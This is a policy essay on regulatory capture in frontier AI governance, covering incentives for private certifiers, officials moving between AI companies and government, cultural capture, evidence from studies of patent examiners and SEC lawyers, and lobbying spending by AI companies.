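Several proposals would give private evaluators an official role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government license competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing bodies could try different methods. Government would oversee the bodies, and the proposal includes safeguards against their lowering standards to attract developers.

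Competition can produce better tests, but the customers are the companies being tested, and a developer seeking legal protection may prefer a cheap, lenient certifier to an inventive one. Auditors in Gujarat were licensed and faced the threat of a ban, but they still competed by charging less than an honest audit cost. California's new law on government-approved auditors could have the same problem.

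Designing private regulators' pay carefully would improve safety tests. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that choose whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies that see this choice before deciding how safe to be. In this model, if government pays only a bounty for each unsafe company caught, good regulators lose their income because their tests deter unsafe behaviour. For example, if careful testing costs $1 million per company and the bounty is $5 million, a regulator whose tests make every company behave safely catches nobody and loses $1 million per company, so it does better by not testing.

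Bova and colleagues instead propose paying the regulator every time, unless government finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught. With a payment of $5 million, a careful regulator earns $4 million. A careless one attracts unsafe companies, fails to catch them and earns nothing if government finds out. This condition is hard to meet because government needs enough expertise to discover what the regulator missed. The basic model also matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the risk that companies will seek out a lenient one.

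If a public body chose each verifier at random, verifiers would not risk losing future work by writing an unfavourable report. The evidence from Gujarat favours this approach over licensing verifiers alone, but the trial there combined random assignment with fixed pay and repeat checks. AI verification would probably need all three.

Government could also combine the two ideas by licensing verifiers for particular subjects, such as biology or cyberattacks, and drawing one at random from those qualified for each test. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to revenue, and a second team would repeat some of the work. Verifiers could still compete, because government could give more assignments to those whose findings held up. Barring verifiers from selling other services to developers would remove another source of dependence, but it would also shrink an already small pool of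 verifiers.

Companies would then have a reason to lobby the body that grants the licences. They might argue that only evaluators with long industry experience are qualified, or that an evaluator who criticizes the industry cannot keep secrets. Each objection would sometimes be right, so the body would need to publish its reasons for each refusal. The draw would be harder to influence, since anyone could check it against the published list.

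## People who move between AI companies and government

Many officials who test AI or write rules for it used to work for the companies that build it, or later go to work for them. Critics call this the revolving door, and it could lead to capture in three ways. An official may go easy on a possible future employer, an agency may learn about the technology mainly from recruits who share one company's outlook, and officials may see things the same way as their former colleagues in industry. The revolving door also brings people who understand AI into government.

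People move in both directions, and outside funders also pay for some people to work in government.

### Officials who join companies

| Person | Public post | Left | Company post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | July 2024 | Senior adviser, Anthropic and Microsoft (October 2025) |
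| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | July 2024 | External affairs, Anthropic (June 2025) |
| George Osborne | British finance minister | July 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries (January 2026) |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | August 2025 | Head of strategic futures, OpenAI (by August 2026) |
| Dan Driscoll | US Army secretary | About September 2026 | Senior counselor for national security modernization, OpenAI (November 2026) |

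Kelly's move looks most like the textbook case. The institute made its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under her leadership (Insurance Journal, 2025), and she now works at Anthropic, according to Concordia's profile *Elizabeth Kelly*. But the institute wasn't obviously lenient toward her future employer, since it published its unflattering findings about Claude's safeguards while she was in charge. She also had good reason to look for other work when she left, because Biden had created the institute and Trump had taken office about two weeks earlier. It would be easier to judge whether the prospect of a job influenced the institute's work if we knew when she first discussed one with Anthropic and whether the institute left any findings out of its report.

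Ball was the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes moves between government and industry. The plan gave OpenAI nothing on copyright, and Ball had argued against California's SB 1047 before he entered government. OpenAI may therefore have hired someone who already agreed with much of its policy. In that case, the hire wouldn't have changed Ball's views, but other officials could learn from it which views lead to jobs.

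George Osborne, the former UK chancellor, is very unlikely to have been seeking his OpenAI job while in office, since the company was only seven months old when he left. *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI* (Ulea, 2025) describes his programme as one that helps governments expand their AI capacity, so his contacts are presumably part of his value. Driscoll, the former US Army Secretary, has much more recent contacts. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an academic, Gwanhoo Lee, who thinks the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. But Army secretaries buy technology more than they regulate it, so the more obvious risk is favouritism over contracts.

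The Revolving Door Project also keeps a list of former Biden officials with ties to the AI industry, which Beaty (2026) introduced in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that such hiring helps companies get lax rules and lucrative contracts. These former officials no longer make policy, so any benefit has to come from their knowledge and contacts. Their contacts will be more valuable in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress.

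### What Britain asked of Sunak

Britain published its reasons for letting former prime minister Rishi Sunak work for Anthropic, so outsiders can judge them. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which could attach conditions but not punish anyone who ignored them.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak noted that he had launched Britain's AI Safety Institute and introduced policies that could benefit Anthropic. However, he had met the company only in groups, and officials knew of no decision he had made about it specifically. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. It worried more about access, and set these limits for two years from his last day in office:

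- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
- He could not advise on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and not where this conflicted with his time as prime minister.

Sunak also said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife founded. He may never use privileged information from his time in office, but the other limits ended in July 2026, nine months after the letter. Parliament's rules still ban him from paid lobbying while he is a member.

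ACOBA set one stricter condition for Booth-Smith, who had applied for an advertised job. It told him not to engage with the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left government. Anthropic hired someone else to do that work. ACOBA also told Booth-Smith not to advise on policies he had handled in office, but outsiders would have trouble checking what he told his colleagues.

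ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, according to *Petitgas, Franck*, the Civil Service Commission's page about another of Sunak's advisers. The government divided ACOBA's work between the commission and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards.

### Company people who join government

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks took the post as a "special government employee", a part-time status that let him keep his job at the firm. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers for both AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, saying he had sold many of his holdings and the rest were too small to affect his judgement.

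In November 2025, the New York Times reported that David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article's conclusions and said he had followed the ethics rules. The count doesn't measure how much money was at stake, which matters more than the number of companies.

Sacks supported overriding state AI laws, which many AI investors wanted. His holdings gave him a motive, but he was already hostile to regulation, and Trump may have picked him for that reason. Showing capture would require evidence that investors secured his appointment to change policy, or that his holdings changed what he did. Sacks had raised money for Trump's campaign, which makes the former plausible but doesn't prove it.

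Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then a managing director of Scale AI, which sells training data and other services to AI developers. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of the White House science office. Biden had made appointees promise to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years, but Trump revoked that pledge on his first day back in office.

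Some people who move from an AI company to government do not share the company's commercial outlook. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, then founded the non-profit from which METR grew. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and gave up his seat on the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board. He had long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so he may well have been harder on developers than a career official would have been. The government had few candidates with similar experience who had never worked for an AI company.

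### Posts that outsiders pay for

Congress has little money for technical staff, so charities pay for some. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The newer Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI or biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The host office gets an expert for free and directs that person's work.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy at several federal departments and congressional committees. Horizon got much of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from existing harms such as bias and towards speculative catastrophes. They also said that the licences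 some of its members favoured would help the leading companies. Horizon replied that it was independent of its funder and did not pursue a particular policy agenda.

Politico reported in December 2023 that the think tank RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, in the same year that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million. The order required developers to report on their largest models. RAND defended its work as independent.

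The foundation clearly had influence, but calling that capture stretches the theory. The theory covers activists only if they use regulation to serve themselves. A donor who wants to prevent disasters and gets a reporting rule has not obviously gained anything that the public loses.

The case would be stronger if the foundation were acting for a company, and it does have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's trust when Biden signed the order, and stepped down that December to avoid conflicts of interest. Yet groups in this network have often wanted more regulation than Anthropic did. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored a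 version of SB 1047 that Anthropic would not support.

People can still object to a rich donor having this much influence. Even if Horizon never tells its fellows what to think, it chooses the pool from which congressional offices pick, and an office with a free expert on biological weapons may spend more time on them. But that objection is about unequal political power, and it would apply just as much to a foundation that paid for experts on bias.

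Capture theory fits better when AI companies pay for the experts. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Such experts can be useful to their sponsors without being biased. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, that extra technical staff sometimes made offices less likely to pursue the most extreme kinds of regulation. That could also benefit the public if those ideas were unworkable.

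### Kwak's theory of cultural capture

The revolving door could also affect officials without a job offer. In the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, US regulators repeatedly did what banks wanted, and many of them probably believed that freer markets were good for the public. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) explains how they might have come to believe this without making any deal with the banks.

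**Group identity.** People favour their own group, even if an experimenter has just created it at random. Kwak describes how staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

People defer to those with high status, even on subjects where that status is irrelevant. In one experiment, players who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz received better offers in an unrelated bargaining game. Wall Street had status from its money, its glamour and the Nobel-winning economists on its side.

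**Relationships.** People care what those they see regularly think of them, so officials who never want a job in industry can still be influenced by friends who took one. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of colleagues who could watch her from behind, unless they rarely shared a shift. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote "I have been corrupted, a little" after a friendly meeting at the US Treasury.

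Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when officials resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, the industry has high status and an appealing social purpose, and the issues are technically difficult. Frontier AI meets these conditions about as well as finance did. Concerns about status came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one expert described politicians who wanted to be seen "with the cool tech CEO". None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, but there were hardly any AI regulators at the time.

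Regulators' sense of identity can also protect an agency from capture. Kwak notes that the Environmental Protection Agency attracts people who want to protect the environment, and a safety institute probably attracts people who worry about AI. This protection may be weakest with a company like Anthropic, whose staff often have the same worries. A tester who distrusts the industry as a whole could still be too trusting of the one company that seems to share their concerns.

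### Capture or a good argument?

Kwak accepts that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because officials always have several reasons for what they believe. The closest he came to proof was in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) investigation of the bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but his colleagues resisted. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses an email in which Reid Muoio, who led the team on such cases, wrote sympathetically of "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak thought this showed that Muoio identified with the defendants. He also admits that he couldn't tell whether the SEC would have won the broader case, and a poor chance of winning would have been a good reason not to bring it.

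An official persuaded by an argument should find it equally convincing whoever makes it, and should drop it if the evidence changes. Researchers could test the first part by giving officials identical memos supporting, say, a longer deadline for reporting AI incidents, half under a developer's name and half under a consumer group's. If officials rated the developer's memo higher, the name would have influenced them. Some deference would be sensible, though, because a developer may know more about how long an investigation takes. It would be more worrying if officials kept deferring to developers whose earlier predictions had turned out wrong.

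In a real dispute, an investigator could check what evidence an official had seen before changing position, and whether the official had asked opponents to respond to it. The British AI Security Institute does well on the second part of the test, since it reported that AI was becoming harder to monitor once its evidence suggested this. The Federal Reserve did worse when the economist Raghuram Rajan warned its main policy conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly and, Kwak writes, the Fed did not change its policy.

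Even a clear failure of this kind would not prove that the industry intended it, because most friendships between officials and company staff begin without any plan to influence policy.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence that future jobs can bias officials comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million decisions between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners' later employers.

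They describe an examiner's decision as

y = θx + η + ε.

Here y is how much patent protection the examiner gives a firm's client, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. The other terms represent what the examiner thinks the application deserves. If θ is positive, wanting the job leads to special treatment. The difficulty is that η, unlike ε, may be related to x, because a firm that files excellent applications may also be an attractive employer.

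The patent office assigns applications within each technical speciality more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy ones from firms they like. The researchers compared each examiner's treatment of different firms, allowing for how often each firm succeeded with other examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate.

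Other results make an innocent explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms near their eventual employer. In the strictest comparison, firms in the same postal district won 5 percentage points more patents.
- The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

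De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that this doesn't require a secret deal, because officials and firms can learn what to expect from past behaviour and industry norms, and so leave no evidence of an agreement.

### Securities lawyers who stayed tough

The prospect of a job at a firm may also make officials work harder. A government lawyer can show expertise by winning difficult cases, which helps if firms want to hire an expert. But if firms want someone with influence over former colleagues, the lawyer has more reason to be agreeable.

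deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers looked at the damages the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

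In cases where the SEC won damages, its lawyers who later joined law firms had won more than its other lawyers. The two groups did not differ in how often their cases involved criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The toughest lawyers were those who later joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this work, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher chance of a charge against the chief executive.

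On some measures, however, lawyers who later joined specialist firms enforced less strictly if they worked in Washington, near senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than their colleagues.

The study covers only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have argued against filing one, and no court record would show it. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, raised a similar objection when he told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

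### What this suggests about AI officials

No comparable study of AI officials appears to exist. One would be hard to do now, because few people have held these posts and the safety institutes publish few decisions about individual companies. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), an overview of the research, finds that the merits of the revolving door vary from agency to agency, so neither study's results can be assumed to hold for AI officials.

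How the prospect of a company job affects an official probably depends a great deal on the kind of job. A tester who hopes to join a company's security team can impress it by finding a serious flaw, while an official who hopes to run its government relations has more to gain from being pleasant. The patent study is more worrying in another respect, because examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an official who might want to work for any of them has a reason not to offend any.

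### Cooling-off periods and scarce experts

Governments can make officials wait before they join or lobby for a company. Kwak thinks longer bans on lobbying a former agency could weaken ties between regulators and industry. American bans often apply only to contact with the official's old agency. Robert Khuzami, the SEC enforcement chief who decided against Kidney's broader case, later joined a large law firm. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains that he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for one year but could advise them behind the scenes.

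A ban on former officials working at AI companies at all would be harder to evade, but it could drive away the people a safety institute most needs. Suppose an engineer who could earn $500,000 a year at an AI company takes a government job at $200,000. Two years of public service cost her $600,000. If she then has to spend a year away from AI companies, teaching for $150,000, the cost rises to $950,000. To offset the added $350,000, the government would have to pay her $375,000 a year, and the safety institutes already struggle to match company pay.

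Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not by themselves justify a ban. A ban could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even if it also biases them.

For technical staff, checking their work is probably better than a long ban. Many ethics rules make officials withdraw from a case once they start discussing a job with the company involved, but that would miss favouritism toward companies that might hire them later. Random assignment is not enough, because the patent office already uses it. An institute could have a second team repeat some of its tests, as in the Gujarat trial, and check whether differences between the two teams' results are related to where the first team's members later went to work.

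Politicians and senior officials are different, because companies hire them largely for their judgement and contacts, and many people want their government jobs. A longer wait would do the public little harm. Britain could also count the limits from the day the new job begins, in which case those on Sunak would have lasted until October 2027.

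## Studies that count industry influence across many cases

A single case can show whether companies weakened a particular rule, but not how often they try or which methods they use most. Researchers have looked for broader patterns by interviewing experts and classifying news reports, while watchdog groups add up what companies spend on lobbying.

### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about American AI policy. Most of the experts worked at American think tanks, universities and advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer, another was a former congressional staffer, and four were based in the EU or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways in which companies might influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ones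 mattered most for AI at the time.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting information) | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |

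The counts record what well-informed outsiders had noticed, so they probably understate anything companies do in private. For example, an outsider would rarely hear of a company threatening to withdraw from a testing agreement. The low score for information overload is easier to believe, because comments to agencies are public. The one expert who raised it was referring to the many companies that had commented on a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risk.

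Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and one of those three thought entry barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer described a subtler possibility, in which a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company then spends little extra on compliance, while its competitors have to catch up.

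Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. This is only mildly reassuring, because no American law on frontier models existed yet, so the experts were judging a policy debate. They also disagreed about what regulation was for, naming 14 goals between them. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### Agenda-setting and academic capture

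Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider before they decide anything. When a company does this well, nobody makes a strict proposal that it would have to defeat.

Several experts were concerned about voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. One think-tank executive said that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. This proved right less than two years later, when California's SB 53 made these policies compulsory for large developers. But a company can set an agenda that also serves the public, and Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation is often beneficial.

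Academic capture is influence over the researchers whom officials rely on for advice. Companies pay for laboratories and professorships, and they own the computers that scholars need to study large models. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a group of people at an academic conference on fairness in computing who were all very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

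The story shows how common such ties are, but it is poor evidence that the ties change anyone's opinions, since these people were still critical. The former congressional staffer suggested that companies can instead support academics who already agree with them. Officials then hear one side's experts more often, without anyone having to change their mind. Wei and colleagues count this as capture only if the academics then influence policy in a way that harms the public.

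### Coding the news

The AI Accountability Lab counted 249 instances of "corporate capture" in news reports rather than interviews. Abeba Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 patterns from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published between 2023 and 2025 around the EU AI Act trilogues and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

The two most common kinds were "narrative capture", mostly claims that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

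With a fixed list of patterns, other researchers can repeat the analysis on different articles and check whether they get similar results. They can also use the list to see which arguments recur and whether AI companies behave like companies in older industries. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares AI companies' techniques with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies.

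Birhane and colleagues define corporate capture as a process in which public bodies come to act for corporations instead of people, but much of their count describes attempts rather than results. The university's summary, for example, explains narrative capture as attempts to influence officials. On that basis, a chief executive who tells a summit that regulation stifles innovation could add to the count even if every government there ignored the speech. Governments did ignore much of what companies said during the trilogues, since the final AI Act contained binding duties and a copyright summary that the largest companies had opposed.

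Elusion of law raises a different problem, because a company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law. Its behaviour becomes relevant to capture if the company persuades the authorities not to enforce the law, and showing this would require separate evidence.

The method also can't establish why a policy changed. Suppose 30 articles report that companies lobbied against outside audits, and the final law contains no audits. Journalists would have written the same articles if the finance ministry had already decided to drop the audits because of their cost. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, the researchers accept that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though they think one may be a sign of the other.

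News coverage is also a biased sample. Reporters quote executives' speeches at summits but seldom cover an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Narratives may therefore be common in the count partly because they are easy to report. The experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews also put agenda-setting first, which gives the finding some independent support, but they too could discuss only what people outside the companies can see.

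### What companies spend in Washington

Lobbying figures have the advantage of coming from legal filings, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers April to June 2026, the most recent quarter with comparable figures for the main AI companies.

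| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Fortune (2026) reported a total of 307 for the previous quarter. Alphabet's number rose from 88 to 111, which more than accounts for the increase. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, also found that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier.

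OpenAI and Anthropic started out spending much less on lobbying, but their spending grew faster. Quartz (2026) reported that their combined spending had roughly doubled in a year. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Only partial figures are available for July to September. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Meta had spent $5.8 million a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 22 percent from the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent from a year before. This total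 should not be compared with the figures in the table, because POGO and Issue One probably count different things. A 22 percent rise implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to only $4.4 million.

Rising spending may equally mean that companies are gaining control or that they are worried. A company has more reason to hire lobbyists when it might lose, and members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI, and its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and on export controls, which the company wants to tighten. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

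### What the totals leave out

The totals include a lot of spending unrelated to frontier AI. On the disclosure form (for example, Anthropic's *Lobbying Report*, 2026), a company reports one sum for the quarter and lists the subjects it lobbied on, but doesn't have to divide the money among them. Meta's $6 million therefore covers privacy, taxes and children's safety online as well as AI. Issue One accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity to a children's safety bill, which would have been an important favour but unrelated to frontier models.

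Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted lobbying by subject instead, and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This measure is more relevant, but copyright owners and many other businesses also lobby on AI, sometimes against the developers, so the figure doesn't show how much AI companies spent.

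The federal totals also miss several kinds of influence:

- **State lobbying.** Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the RAISE Act a month earlier, and the governor had not yet negotiated the changes to it.
- **Election spending.** Anthropic's gift to Public First's non-profit in February 2026 was about ten times what the company spent on lobbying in the second quarter.
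- **Advertising.** One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned a $25 million campaign about the benefits of AI by the trade association TechNet. At the rate TechNet spent on federal lobbying in spring 2026, $440,000 a quarter, that sum would last about 14 years.
- **Written comments.** The Act exempts replies to an agency's public request for comments, such as those that Tran and colleagues studied.
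- **Access for executives.** A chief executive who occasionally meets the president does not have to register as a lobbyist. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council, and none of them appears in a count of lobbyists for that reason.

Even a complete total would only measure effort, some of which cancels out when companies lobby against each other, as in Becker's model.

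### Matching requests with laws

A better study would compare what companies asked for with what legislators enacted. Yackee and Yackee did something similar for older federal rules, and Fan and Yao for environmental ones. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison for AI laws, although the main documents it would need, dated letters and successive drafts, are public in California and partly public in the EU.

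A study that counts industry influence across many cases would also need to count requests from people outside the industry. Suppose companies make 40 requests about a bill and legislators grant 20, while campaigners make 40 and get 10. The companies seem to have twice the influence. But if the legislature's own analysts had proposed 12 of the companies' 20 changes before any company asked, lobbying might explain only eight of the companies' successes, compared with ten of the campaigners'. The study would have to check the campaigners' list in the same way.

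Requests also differ in importance. A company that wins nine clarifications of wording but fails to remove an audit requirement has a success rate of 90 percent, even though it lost on the most important request. Companies may also leave out requests they expect legislators to reject, which makes their success rate look higher. Researchers would have to judge the importance of each request before learning its outcome, because the outcome could influence their judgement.

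This work now takes much less labor because language models can search thousands of pages for matching passages. People would still have to check the results, as Tran and colleagues did for the simpler task of extracting citations.

### Capture as an accusation

Wei and colleagues warn against announcing that AI policy has already been captured. They think such a claim could be premature while the debate continues, and could be counterproductive. Their source for the second point is the sociologist Laura Adler's *Framing disruption* (2021), a study of how Boston deregulated its taxi and ride-hailing industry.

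Boston had long limited the number of taxis by requiring each to have a licence called a medallion. Uber and Lyft then offered rides in cars without medallions. Adler argues that describing the existing rules as the product of regulatory capture made deregulation seem legitimate. A company that ignored the rules could look like a reformer if taxi owners had written them for their own benefit.

The accusation was plausible. A cap on the number of taxis protects existing owners, much as Stigler would have expected. But cities also regulate taxis to ensure that cars are safe and insured and that drivers have no history of violence. Evidence that the industry captured the cap does not show that the safety rules are worthless, and anyone who wants to abolish both has an obvious reason to conflate them.

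An economist among the experts interviewed in 2024 thought AI companies might copy Uber by disrupting a regulated market until the authorities had to legalise what they were doing. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies and investors who would benefit if people believed them. Their examples include Andreessen and LeCun. Critics of Anthropic's proposals made the same accusation in 2026.

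When someone alleges capture, the remedy they propose is more informative than their motive. If a testing rule would cost small developers too much, legislators can exempt them or pay for the tests. That cost is no reason to drop a duty to report dangerous incidents, because reporting costs little. Someone who wants to repeal a whole law on grounds of capture should be able to show that the public would be better off without it, which is the test that separates strong capture from weak capture in Moss and Carpenter's distinction.

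Critics of the industry can also misuse the word "capture". The AI Accountability Lab recommends keeping public and private interests apart and adopting binding rules for contact between governments and companies. Such rules could make lobbying easier to trace. But if officials treat every conversation with a developer as evidence of capture, they may stop talking to developers, and would then know less about the models they are supposed to regulate.
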